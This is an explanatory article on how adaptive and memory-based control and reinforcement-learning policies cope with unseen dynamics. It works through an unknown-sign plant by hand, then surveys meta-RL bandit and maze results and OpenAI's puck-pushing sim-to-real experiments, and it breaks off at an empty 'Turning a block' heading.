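# Adaptive and memory-based policies under unseen dynamics

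## Recovery under unknown dynamics, with a worked example

In control engineering and reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial, error and reward), a policy is the function that turns what an agent observes into its next action. For modern robots and game agents, it is usually a neural network. Training sets the network's weights, mostly in simulation, and they then stay fixed while the agent operates. Operating conditions rarely match the simulation. The floor may be slicker, the robot may carry an unmodelled load, a motor may have burnt out, or a game may have unfamiliar rules.

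Some policies cope with unseen dynamics by choosing each action partly from a history of past observations and actions, and for some agents also rewards. Their behaviour changes within a run although their weights stay fixed, which is usually called in-context adaptation. Control engineers have worked on the same problem since well before neural networks were applied to it, and a few of their cases are small enough to solve completely by hand.

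### Target sets and basins

Whether a policy recovers depends on how we define recovery, and Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system works well here. *The ground of optimization*, his essay on optimization as a physical process, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. The small set is the target set and the larger one is the basin of attraction, or basin. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if it is kicked halfway down. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system. They also come to rest, but nudging one changes the final arrangement, so there is no particular set of arrangements to which they return.

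Another of Flint's cases is a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate to reduce an error function. If someone overwrites the estimate with a debugger while the program runs, the following steps bring it back to the same answer, whereas most code would crash or print something wrong.

Flint's definition applies to the whole system rather than to an optimizer inside it. A tree, for example, regrows after losing a branch, though it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. For a trained policy, the basin therefore belongs to the closed loop of policy and environment, which act on each other at every step. Whether a robot tends towards "upright and walking at the commanded speed" depends on the robot, floor and network together, so putting the same network on a different robot creates a different loop with a different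 basin. The definition also doesn't require a search, plan or goal inside the policy, so a single multiplication can be enough. Whether some policies contain an internal optimizer is a separate question, with its own competing definitions.

The essay describes robustness in terms of the number of dimensions along which one can disturb the system and the size of the disturbance it absorbs along each. Adding a capable robot to the ball's valley makes the system robust along new dimensions, since the robot can lift the ball over a wall built across the slope. The robot also adds weak points, because one cut wire or one flipped bit in its code can end the system's tendency to bring the ball to the bottom.

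### Hidden parameters and three designs

Many disturbances change how a robot's state evolves without changing the state directly. Friction, payload, motor strength and broken joints are hidden parameters, which are features of the dynamics that vary between runs and that the policy does not observe. In Flint's terms, they are further dimensions of the configuration, but the loop usually cannot restore them to their earlier values. For example, a robot that stumbles under a load can return to walking while still carrying the load.

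The basin worth measuring is therefore a set of pairs. Write x₀ for the starting state and θ for the values of the hidden parameters. The basin of a policy is the set of all pairs (x₀, θ) from which the closed loop reaches the target set without failing on the way. A policy can have a wide basin at one value of θ and almost none at another, and a single figure for "how hard a shove it survives" hides that. (Strictly, the contents of the policy's memory belong to the starting point as well. In what follows the memory starts out empty.)

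A designer has three options:

- a fixed policy, which receives neither θ nor a history and has to tolerate every value with one rule;
- an informed policy, which receives θ as an additional input;
- an inferring policy, which works out θ, or as much of it as the task requires, from history.

Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, calls the hidden parameters "context" and divides policies in nearly the same way, into context-oblivious policies and context-aware ones, which either observe the context or estimate it from past observations. Domain randomization trains a policy in simulation with physical parameters repeatedly resampled from wide ranges, as OpenAI did for a robot hand. It can produce either a fixed policy or one that infers the context. Biedenkapp notes that when the policy is blind to the context, this training produces behaviour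 that works on average but is often suboptimal in any particular environment.

A fixed policy can also be much worse than second-best. In Biedenkapp's toy example, the action and the context are one bit each, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The observation is the same in both contexts, so a policy that always picks the same action gets full reward in one context and none in the other, and more training does not help. An inferring policy that records its last reward needs one try to identify the context.

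Claims about "unseen" dynamics mix up three situations. Suppose training varied a robot's payload between 0 and 5 kg. A payload of 3.7 kg may never have come up in the simulator, but it lies inside the training range. A payload of 8 kg lies outside it. A half-full water tank that sloshes is a kind of change that training never included, whatever the tank weighs. In Flint's terms, the 8 kg payload is a larger disturbance along a familiar dimension, while the sloshing adds a new dimension.

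### A plant with an unknown sign

Engineers call the thing under control the plant. Here is about the smallest plant in which a hidden parameter decides everything:

x' = 1.5x + b·u

The state is x now and x' one step later, u is the policy's action, and b is either +1 or −1. When u = 0, x grows by half at every step. The policy observes x exactly but not b, so it cannot tell in advance whether a push to the right will move the state right or left, as with a motor whose two wires may be swapped. The target set is the single point x = 0, and the run fails if |x| ever exceeds 10.

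The natural fixed policy applies a control proportional to the state, u = −kx, with constant gain k. Then x' = (1.5 − bk)x, and the state shrinks only if 1.5 − bk lies between −1 and 1. This requires k to be between 0.5 and 2.5 if b = +1, and between −2.5 and −0.5 if b = −1. These intervals do not overlap, so no single gain works for both signs of b. With k = 1.5, the state reaches zero in one step if b = +1 but triples at every step if b = −1.

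An informed policy has no difficulty. It sets u = −1.5bx and lands on zero in one step from any |x| up to 10.

An inferring policy can start with a small test push, u = 0.1, whatever the state. The next state is 1.5x + 0.1b. Since the policy has x and u in memory, it can subtract 1.5x and divide by 0.1 to get b exactly, then act as the informed policy does. For example, if x = 4 and b = −1, the test push leads to 5.9. Without the push the state would have been 6, so b must be −1. Applying u = 8.85 then brings the state to zero.

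The test takes one step, during which x grows by half. The loop survives if 1.5|x| + 0.1 is at most 10, so the basin extends to |x| = 6.6 instead of 10. A smaller push barely helps, since the limit is 6.67 as the push approaches zero. No policy can exceed 6.67 for both signs, because whatever u it picks first, one of the two signs makes the next |x| at least 1.5 times the current one.

A bolder policy skips the test. It assumes b = +1, applies u = −1.5x, and corrects its guess if the result shows it to be wrong. Acting on the current estimate as if it were true is called certainty equivalence in control theory, and *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) treats it as the naïve option for a similar one-dimensional system. If b is actually −1, the first action triples x, so the loop recovers only if |x| starts at 3.3 or less.

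The largest |x| from which each policy recovers:

| Policy | if b = +1 | if b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gain, k = 1.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Told b | 10 | 10 |
| Test push of 0.1, then cancel | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Assume b = +1, then correct | 10 | 3.3 |

With all starting states between −10 and 10 and both signs weighted equally, the last two policies each recover from about two thirds of the pairs. Their average success rates are the same, but one is guaranteed to recover under both signs up to |x| = 6.6, while the other fails beyond 3.3 when its guess is wrong. A mixture of the two recovers from about five sixths of the pairs. It makes a test push when |x| is at most 6.6 and guesses the sign when |x| is above 6.67, where no policy can rescue both signs.

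### Actions that steer and actions that inform

An action in this problem both moves the state and reveals b, which control theorists call dual control. A policy that considers only how its action moves the state can fail completely. Suppose such a policy assigns even odds to the two signs of b and minimizes the expected square of the next state, 2.25x² + u². It chooses u = 0, which makes the next state 1.5x for either sign. The odds therefore stay even, and the policy keeps choosing zero until |x| passes 10. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that a controller that looks only one step ahead reduces its actions when it is uncertain and never probes.

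When to probe depends on the state. *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) simulates an unstable two-dimensional system that starts close to a direction along which it settles by itself. For three steps the controller does nothing, because exploration is not worthwhile in that region. Then it randomizes its action for one step and quickly learns the unknown parameters.

The push of 0.1 was enough only because nothing else disturbed x. If an outside force adds anything between −0.5 and 0.5 at each step, it can hide the effect of a 0.1 push, and the policy may well infer the wrong sign. The push then has to exceed 0.5, the guaranteed basin shrinks to just under 6, and the best achievable target set becomes a small interval around zero. A disturbance chosen adversarially does more damage than a random one. *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* (2020) constructs an adaptive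 controller for plants whose input direction is unknown, with a guaranteed bound on how strongly the loop amplifies disturbances. The worst disturbance for that controller grows exponentially, which keeps the current state large compared with all past data, so the evidence about the sign never becomes conclusive.

The same plant also illustrates the difference between the senses of "unseen". Suppose training used only b = +1 and b = −1, and b is now 4. The policy with the test push computes b = 4, divides by it and recovers from any x with |x| up to 6.4. Another policy might have learned to identify only the sign of b from its test. The two behave identically in training, so success there does not show which one has been learned. With b = 4, the second policy detects only that b is positive, applies u = −1.5x and turns x into −4.5x.

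Now suppose b stays at +1 but the growth factor, which never varied in training, changes from 1.5 to 1.8. From x = 2, the test push leads to 3.7. The policy predicts 3 without a push, so it attributes the whole difference of 0.7 to its own action and estimates that b = 7. Its corrections are then far too weak, and if it keeps that estimate, the state grows to 5.9, 9.3 and then 14.8. Memory does not help here because the policy still uses the old growth factor to estimate b from its record.

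Hidden parameters may also change during a run. Biedenkapp mentions a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass to let a pedestrian pass. In the sign example, if the sign flips and something then moves the state away from zero, a policy that computed b only once will triple its error at every step. Recomputing b after every action fixes this after one bad step.

### Linear memory is not enough

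The policy with the test push has memory and is nonlinear, since it multiplies the current state by an estimate of b computed from earlier states. It needs both properties. Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier (2026) prove in *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* that no linear controller, however much memory it has, stabilizes this plant for both signs of b.

Their proof uses frequency-domain feedback theory, but a shorter argument works for this plant. A linear loop settles only if all roots of its characteristic polynomial lie inside the unit circle. Here the polynomial is (z − 1.5)·D(z) − b·N(z), where the polynomials D and N describe the controller and D has leading coefficient 1. A polynomial with leading coefficient 1 and all its roots inside the unit circle is positive at every real z ≥ 1. At z = 1.5 the first term is zero, which leaves −N(1.5) for b = +1 and +N(1.5) for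 b = −1. These can't both be positive, so no single linear controller can make the loop settle for both values of b.

Linear memory does help when the unknown is instead the sign of the growth factor, so that x' = 1.5x + u or x' = −1.5x + u. A fixed gain still fails, because the two plants need gains from the same two disjoint intervals as before. But the rule "u equals −0.75 times the previous state" stabilizes both plants without estimating anything. Zeng and colleagues give the exact limits for two unstable plants that respond equally to the action. A memoryless linear controller can stabilize both if their growth factors differ by less than 2, and one that also uses the previous state can stabilize both if they differ by less than 4. In their numerical trials on two plants that respond to the same action with different strengths, the tolerable difference in strength kept rising as they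 lengthened the history.

### A memoryless law that works anyway

It would be tempting to conclude that a policy without memory cannot deal with the unknown sign. That is false once the limit of 10 is gone. Divide the sizes of x into bands, each three times as wide as the one before: from 1 to 3, from 3 to 9, from 9 to 27, and likewise downwards towards zero. Band n runs from 3ⁿ up to but not including 3ⁿ⁺¹. The law is

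- u = −1.5x if n is even,
- u = +1.5x if n is odd,

and u = 0 at x = 0. In every band the law amounts to a guess about b. If the guess is right, the state is zero one step later. If it is wrong, x triples and so lands exactly one band further out, where the law makes the opposite guess. That one is right. Take x = 2 and b = −1: the law picks u = −3, the state goes to 6, there the law picks u = +9, and the state goes to zero. Two steps suffice for either sign and from any starting point, and the action depends on nothing but the current observation.

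The policy stores nothing, but a wrong guess makes x grow, and the policy chooses its action from x, so the state serves as its memory. An older method from continuous-time control stores this information in the controller instead. In the early 1980s, Roger Nussbaum showed that a reasonably regular feedback can stabilize a one-dimensional linear system without knowledge of the sign of b. In the version presented by Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025) in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, the controller keeps one extra number k, which grows at the rate x², and sets u = N(k)·x with, for example, N(k) = k·sin√k. As long as x stays away from zero, k grows and the gain N(k) swings between positive and negative with increasing amplitude. Eventually the gain is strong enough in the right direction, x decays to zero, and k stops growing. Berger and his co-authors also construct the mirror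 image of the band law, a plant whose own response to the action alternates in sign as the action gets larger, so that a feedback and its exact reverse both bring the state to zero.

Using the state as memory has two drawbacks. With the limit of 10 restored, the band law guarantees recovery for both signs of b only from |x| up to 3.3, no better than the policy that guesses b = +1. Disturbances can also corrupt the memory. From x = 2.9 with b = −1, the wrong guess takes the state to 8.7, where the law would correct itself. But if a disturbance of 0.5 pushes the state to 9.2, into the next band, the law repeats the wrong guess and x reaches 27.6 before the correction.

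There are also sets of plants that no single memoryless law can stabilize. *Robust Stabilization of Discrete-Time Linear Systems Requires Nonlinear Dynamic Feedback* (Shakouri, Heidema and van Waarde, 2026) gives an example in which the plant is either x' = 2x + u or x' = b·u, with b anywhere between −1 and 1. Let u = g(x) be any memoryless law. If g(x) is smaller in size than x for every nonzero x, it is too weak to stop the first plant's state from growing at every step. Otherwise, there is some nonzero state x₀ at which g(x₀) is at least as large in size as x₀. Then b = x₀/g(x₀) lies between −1 and 1, and with this value the second plant stays at x₀ forever, even though u = 0 would have brought it to zero in one step. A policy with memory can stabilize every plant in the set by applying u = 0 for one step and then, if the state has doubled instead of going to zero, applying u = −2x.

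Shakouri and colleagues prove that a nonlinear policy with memory is also sufficient. For any closed and bounded set of linear plants, each of which can be stabilized when its parameters are known, a single policy stabilizes every plant in the set and needs to store only two numbers. The policy has a finite list of gains, chosen so that at least one works for each plant. It applies one gain for as long as a certain measure of the state's size falls fast enough, then moves to the next one on the list. It never estimates the plant's parameters. In a simulation of a two-wheeled balancing robot with five physical coefficients, each uncertain by 5%, the list had 108 gains, and in the run shown the policy tried and dropped 23 before settling on the 24th.

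The theorem does not limit how large the state can grow while the policy tries the gains in its list. The proof does bound this temporary growth, but the bound can increase exponentially with the number of gains. A robot that falls over at |x| = 10 may fall before the policy reaches the 24th gain.

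## Recurrent agents trained across many tasks

The adaptive policies in the sign example were worked out by hand, which required knowing the form of the equations. Nobody can do that for a legged robot or a video game. In November 2016, two groups published nearly the same method for learning such a policy instead. They trained a recurrent network with ordinary reinforcement learning on a long series of different tasks. The network passes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, and this vector serves as the policy's memory.

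*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used mostly tasks with little structure, such as randomly generated bandits, while *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) concentrated on families of tasks with some regularity to exploit. Researchers now call this approach meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL. It uses reinforcement learning over many tasks to train an agent to learn quickly within each new one. In their survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) count RL² as the first landmark among methods that adapt through memory.

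### The training set-up

In RL², training repeats this loop:

1. Draw a task at random from a chosen distribution and reset the hidden state. The designer needs a program that generates tasks, but no formula for their distribution.
2. At every step, feed the network the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that is 1 if the trial has just ended and 0 otherwise. Placeholder values fill in at the first step.
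3. Sample an action from the probabilities that the network puts out, and carry the new hidden state forward.
4. When a trial ends, return the environment to a start state and leave the hidden state alone.
5. After a fixed number of trials on the same task, end the episode, wipe the hidden state and draw another task.

(Duan and colleagues use "trial" and "episode" the other way round.) The training algorithm then changes the weights to raise the expected reward over the whole episode, with later rewards slightly discounted.

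The network uses the last action and reward together to identify which actions were rewarded. When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input, their agent's performance fell to chance on every bandit task. The flag lets the network distinguish a jump in the observation caused by a reset from one caused by the agent's own action.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent on new tasks with the learning rate set to zero, and it still improved within each episode. The agent therefore has two kinds of learning, a slow one that changed the weights over thousands of episodes and a fast one that takes place in the hidden state. The name RL² refers to this nesting of one reinforcement learner inside another.

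### Why the objective produces exploration

The agent learns to explore because its training objective sums reward over the whole episode, even though the loop contains no explicit instruction to explore. An example is a small bandit, which is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown payout rates. Each pull counts as one trial.

Suppose each episode allows three pulls, divided in any way between two arms. Arm K gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 in every episode. Arm U gives a reward of 1 with probability p, and each episode draws a new p uniformly between 0 and 1. The policy never sees p. Averaged over episodes, the first pull of U gives a reward half the time, so a policy trained to maximize the reward of a single pull would always choose K.

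If the objective is the total reward over three pulls, the policy should try U first. By Bayes' rule, after w wins and l losses on U, the probability that it pays next time is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). If the first pull of U wins, this probability rises to 2/3 and the policy should pull U again. A second win raises it to 3/4, so the third pull also goes to U, while a loss returns it to 1/2, so the third pull goes to K. After a first win, the last two pulls therefore yield an average of 2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0.55) = 1.35. If the first pull of U loses, the probability drops to 1/3, and the policy should pull K twice, for an average of 1.10. The expected total from starting with U is 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.35) + (0.5 × 1.10) = 1.725.

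| Policy | Average reward over three pulls |
|---|---|
| Always K (the best memoryless policy) | 1.65 |
| K once, then try U and follow the result | 1.658 |
| Try U first and follow the result | 1.725 |
| Told p at the start | 1.954 |

The first pull of U returns 0.05 less than K would, but the information from it adds 0.125 over the next two pulls, for a net gain of 0.075. Waiting one pull before trying U loses most of that gain, because fewer pulls remain in which to use the information.

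The general form of this calculation is the Bayes-adaptive decision problem. Its state is a pair (s, β), where s is the ordinary state and β is a belief, meaning a probability for each task m that the agent might be in. After an action a that leads to reward r and next state s', the new belief β'(m) is proportional to β(m) times the probability of that outcome in task m. The value of a pair is

V(s, β) = max over a of the expected value of r + V(s', β'),

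with one step fewer remaining on the right-hand side and the expectation taken over tasks weighted by β. There is no separate bonus for exploring. An action that sharpens the belief has a higher value because V is higher at sharper beliefs. In the sign example β is a single number, the probability that b = +1. This is dual control again, and Duan and colleagues trace the idea to Feldbaum's work of 1960. Feldbaum pointed out that dynamic programming solves such problems in principle, though seldom in practice, since the space of beliefs is usually far too large.

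Meta-RL avoids calculating the belief. The average reward over randomly drawn training tasks equals the expectation under the starting belief, and the network can use the whole history, so the best policy it could learn is Bayes-optimal for that distribution of tasks. Training may not reach that policy, and the argument does not establish whether the hidden state contains anything like β. Later researchers investigated that question by comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian agents.

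### Bandits, random tasks and mazes

Duan and colleagues tested how close training comes. They drew each arm's payout rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and compared RL² with algorithms that people had designed for bandits. Thompson sampling draws a payout rate for each arm from the current belief and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB1 adds to each arm's average a margin that shrinks as pulls of that arm accumulate, and takes the highest total. The Gittins index, which they had to approximate, gives Bayes-optimal play when a bandit runs forever with discounted rewards. Total rewards, averaged over 1,000 new bandits, were as follows for some of the settings:

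| Pulls, arms | Random | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100, 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500, 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500, 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² matches or slightly beats the designed algorithms in short episodes, where those algorithms are not necessarily optimal, but does worse in the longest ones. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate recorded play by the Gittins method, and it performed as well as that method. So the network could represent a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

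Results on random decision problems were similar. Each problem had 10 states and 5 actions, with random transitions and noisy rewards, and each trial lasted 10 steps. Over 10 trials, RL² collected an average reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best of six designed algorithms and 100.1 for random actions. Over 100 trials, it collected 1,913.7, against 1,973.9 for the best of the six. Ten trials are too few to learn the task properly, because their 100 steps allow an average of only two visits to each of the 50 combinations of state and action. Duan and colleagues suggest that their agent did well over 10 trials because it stopped exploring earlier than the others.

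The maze experiments tested whether the method works from images. The agent had two trials in each 5 × 5 maze to find a target that stayed in place between them. In 1,000 new mazes, its successful trials averaged 52.4 steps the first time and 39.1 the second. The only baseline was the agent's own first trial. On 9 × 9 mazes, larger than any in training, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8 steps. The second trial took no more steps than the first in 71.4% of these mazes, compared with 91.7% of the small ones. Three further trials brought no more improvement at either size. Occasionally the agent found the target in the first trial but searched for it again in the second. These results come from the best training run, and runs from different starting weights varied greatly.

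Wang and colleagues studied how the distribution of training tasks affects the learned strategy. In one family of bandits, the two payout rates always added up to 1, so pulling either arm gave information about both. Agents trained on this family performed about as well on it as the Gittins method and better than agents trained on independent arms, but they did worse on independent arms. They had learned a regularity that no longer held, much like the policy that keeps using a growth factor of 1.5 when the real one is 1.8. Agents trained on one structured family often transferred to a neighbouring one. Those trained with payout rates of 0.25 and 0.75 did well enough at rates of 0.4 and 0.6, although those trained at 0.4 and 0.6 transferred poorly to 0.25 and 0.75.

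Another of their bandits has an arm that reveals which arm is best but gives little reward itself. Of the eleven arms, nine give a reward of 1, a target arm gives 5, and the informative arm gives between 0.1 and 1, with the amount encoding which arm is the target. On the first pull, the informative arm gives 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for any other. The trained agent pulled it once and then pulled the target four times, which gives an average total of 20.55 over the five pulls. An agent that instead tries the other arms one at a time until it finds the target averages 11 over five pulls. Thompson sampling searched this way even with the correct prior, because it only pulls arms that might be the best.

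Payout rates can also drift during an episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on both kinds of episode and then fitted a standard learning rule to its choices. The fitted learning rate was higher in the fast-changing episodes, even though the agent's sequence of rewards was the only indication of which kind of episode it was in.

### The two-step task

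Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free control, which repeats whatever led to reward, from model-based control, which uses knowledge of where each action leads to choose the one that is best now. In Wang and colleagues' version, the agent starts in state S1 and chooses between two actions. The first leads to S2 with probability 0.75 and to S3 with probability 0.25, and the second has these odds reversed. One of S2 and S3 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and which state is which is set at random for each episode.

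A reward after an unlikely transition is informative. Suppose the agent takes the second action, which rarely leads to S2, but lands there and receives a reward. S2 is now the better state with probability 0.9, and the first action leads there more often. The agent should therefore switch to the first action, which has an expected reward of 0.66 on the next attempt, compared with 0.34 for the second. A model-free learner tends to repeat the second action instead.

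The trained agent did switch, and its choices overall had the pattern that neuroscientists read as model-based, even though the algorithm that trained it was model-free. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) presents the result as "model-based" behaviour that emerges from meta-RL. It also describes later experiments by Hattori and co-workers that fit the division into slow and fast learning. In those experiments, learning across sessions depended on changing synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on recurrent activity there.

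Wang and colleagues were more cautious about how their network produces this pattern. Earlier work by Akam, Costa and Dayan had shown that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the state produces the same pattern, and Wang and colleagues suspected that their network worked this way. The transition probabilities never changed between episodes, so the only unknown was whether S2 or S3 gave more reward. An agent could track this from its rewards and apply a fixed rule learned in training, taking the first action if S2 was better and the second if S3 was. This would require memory but not looking ahead. The pattern of choices therefore shows that the learned procedure differs from the algorithm that trained it, but not whether the network plans. Whether either kind of procedure counts as internal optimization depends on the definition.

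### Memory when nothing is hidden

In all of these tasks, the observations are incomplete. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a policy for unfamiliar environments generally needs memory even if each individual environment is fully observed.

In the main example, the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must guess its category. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1 and the agent tries again with the same picture, while a right guess ends the episode. The picture determines the category, so the ideal policy needs no memory. An agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to always guess the same category for a given picture, which works perfectly on the training pictures. When it misjudges a new picture, however, it repeats the same wrong guess until the episode ends. Two simple variants, one that guesses at random after a first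 mistake and one that tries its candidate categories in order, performed identically in training and better on new pictures.

An example shows how much memory helps here. Suppose that, judging from the training set, a new picture has a 0.8 probability of being a shirt and a 0.2 probability of being a coat. A policy that always guesses "shirt" never gets the right answer in a fifth of cases. A policy with memory guesses "shirt" first and "coat" if that is wrong, so it makes 0.2 mistakes on average. The best memoryless policy guesses at random, with odds that Ghosh and colleagues show to be proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. In this example, it guesses "shirt" two times in three and makes 0.8 mistakes on average.

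A finite training set is compatible with many possible worlds, which agree on the training environments and differ elsewhere. A new environment is in effect a draw from these worlds, and the problem is partly observed because the agent does not see which one it got. If the prior over worlds is right, expected reward in this problem equals expected reward in new environments. The best policy generally depends on history, because what has happened so far is evidence about which world the agent is in. In the sign example's notation, θ now includes everything that training left undetermined.

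Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the best policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every possible world. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can use a map, which always works if read correctly, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time. The map is better in every training zoo, but peeking is better in a new zoo if the robot misreads more than 5% of maps.

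Memory adds nothing, however, if one policy is optimal in all the possible worlds. The equality also assumes a correct prior, so it guarantees nothing about kinds of change that had zero probability under that prior. Ghosh and colleagues tested an ensemble of four memoryless policies on video games. It beat a standard algorithm on three of four games, which supports taking uncertainty into account but does not test memory.

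Giving the clothing agent a recurrent network would not be enough either. Once it has memorized the training pictures, it never guesses wrong on them, so training no longer rewards a good second guess. The tasks in RL² do reward good second guesses, because the agent starts each new bandit or maze uncertain.

### Adapting by changing the weights

A policy can also adapt by continuing to train while it runs. In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018) built one agent that adapts this way and another that adapts through memory. In both, a network predicts the next state from the current state and action. A planner uses this network to evaluate candidate action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again.

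The gradient version updates the network's weights before every planning step. Starting from stored weights θ*, it takes one gradient descent step to reduce its prediction error on the last few time steps (16 or 32 in the simulations with legged bodies). After the action, it discards the update and returns to θ*. Training selects θ* so that one such update on recent data gives good predictions of the next few time steps. In the memory version, a recurrent network updates its hidden state instead.

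The gradient version always restarts from θ*, so its adapted weights are a fixed function of the recent history, just as the recurrent version's hidden state is. The two versions differ in where the update rule comes from. Gradient descent is a fixed rule that follows the prediction error, even in situations unlike any in training. The recurrent network learned its rule from the training tasks, and that rule has no guarantee of working outside them. This may be why the gradient version was better overall in simulation, both with sudden failures and with failures unseen in training, but Nagabandi and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The recurrent version had strengths where a longer history helped.

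They then tested the gradient version on a small six-legged robot, training it on data from about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces (carpet, styrofoam and turf). The robot then had to follow set paths under conditions that were not in its training: with a leg missing, across slopes, while pulling a load, and with an error in its estimate of its own pose. The gradient version followed the paths much better than a model that did not adapt, and better than an ordinary model that took gradient steps at run time without having been trained for it. The second comparison is more informative because it shows that choosing weights that adapt well matters as much as updating them at run time.

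On the three training surfaces, adaptation made no clear difference. The adaptive model had the lower path error in five of twelve comparisons, the fixed model in six, and they tied in one. The missing-leg result is therefore evidence that a robot using changing weights and a planner can recover from a kind of change left out of training. It does not show that a memory-based model can do the same, because robot experiments were costly and the group tested only the gradient version on hardware. In a separate simulation of a robot arm, models trained on a wider range of outside forces generally coped better with new ones, and the model trained without any did worst.

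### Plain recurrent agents against specialized methods

For several years after 2016, papers proposing new methods often reported that plain recurrent agents did badly. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, suspected that these agents had been poorly implemented. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the full state.) They carefully tuned a recurrent agent and ran it on the benchmarks used for six specialized methods. It did about as well as those methods or better in 18 of 21 environments.

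Two of the changes had little to do with memory. Earlier versions often used one recurrent network both to pick actions and to predict future reward. This shared network failed to learn at all on two simple tasks, and using separate networks fixed the problem. Ni and colleagues also switched to off-policy algorithms, which reuse data from earlier versions of the policy and so need less new experience.

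The recurrent agents did worse mainly against variBAD, a method that trains an extra network to estimate the task explicitly and gives the estimate to the policy. VariBAD did better on two tasks in which a simulated four-legged or humanoid body has to run in an unknown direction. Ni and colleagues note that off-policy algorithms do worse on these tasks even when the direction is visible, so inferring the task may not have been the problem.

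One benchmark tests unseen dynamics directly by varying hidden properties of a simulated one-legged hopper. Agents train on a narrow range of values and are tested on a range that does not overlap with it. The recurrent agent matched a specialized robust method inside the training range and beat it outside, without access to the hidden values that the other method used in training. More history did not always help, since shortening the training sequences from 64 steps to 5 raised the hopper's success rate outside the training range from 29% to 42%.

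The comparison somewhat favors the recurrent agent, because Ni and colleagues picked its best configuration separately for each benchmark. They also included an agent given the hidden values, intended as an upper limit on performance, but the recurrent agent often beat it. They attribute this to running the informed agent with settings tuned for the recurrent one. The recurrent agent also took 17.5 times as long to train as one specialized method for the same number of simulated steps.

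The 2026 survey by Hoppmann and Scholz covers larger agents, many of which use a Transformer instead of a recurrent network. It includes no new comparison of plain and specialized methods. Hoppmann and Scholz criticize papers in the field for rarely defining their performance measures mathematically, which makes fair comparison difficult. For example, a score for the fifth trial and a score summed over all five can rank the same two agents differently, because only the summed score penalizes exploration.

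## OpenAI's robot hand

RL² was tested only in software, on bandits and mazes, but a robot policy trained in simulation has to work on a real machine that the simulator models imperfectly. OpenAI worked on this problem from 2017 to 2019, first with an arm that pushes a puck, then a hand that turns a block, and finally a hand that solves a Rubik's Cube. All three projects combined a recurrent policy with domain randomization, and the last was based directly on RL².

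### Pushing a puck

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a policy in simulation to push a puck across a table to a random target, then ran it on a real seven-jointed arm. The simulation varied 95 parameters, most of which took new values at the start of each run and then stayed fixed. The mass of each arm link ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the puck's friction ranged over a factor of 50. Sensor noise and the delay between actions changed at every step.

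The policy's memory was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, which received the current state and the last action. Training did not specify what the LSTM should store. An earlier method by Yu and co-workers trained a separate module to predict named quantities such as mass and friction, which the designer had to choose in advance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses the term implicit estimation when a network infers the dynamics without such a list. Randomized training can also produce a fixed policy that estimates nothing, so the comparison with memoryless policies is important for judging whether the LSTM policy infers the dynamics.

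| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Memoryless | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Sees the last 8 states and actions | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomization | 0.51 | 0 | 10 |

Randomization made the largest difference, raising the memoryless policy's success rate on the real arm from zero to two thirds. The recurrent policy's rate was 0.22 higher than the memoryless policy's, but that lead is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference. The policy with the eight-step window nearly matched the recurrent one in simulation but did hardly better than the memoryless one on the real arm.

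Peng and colleagues also stuck a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which reduced its friction and changed how it slid. The recurrent policy's success rate was 0.91, about the same as without the chips. They did not run this test on the memoryless policy, so the result could come from a fixed rule that tolerates such changes as easily as from adaptation.

Memory did not make up for missing variety in training. The success rate on the real arm fell to 0.29 for recurrent policies trained with a fixed delay between actions, and to 0.25 for those trained without sensor noise. It was 0.48 when the puck's friction was fixed during training and 0.64 when the mass of the arm's links was fixed.

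### Turning a block

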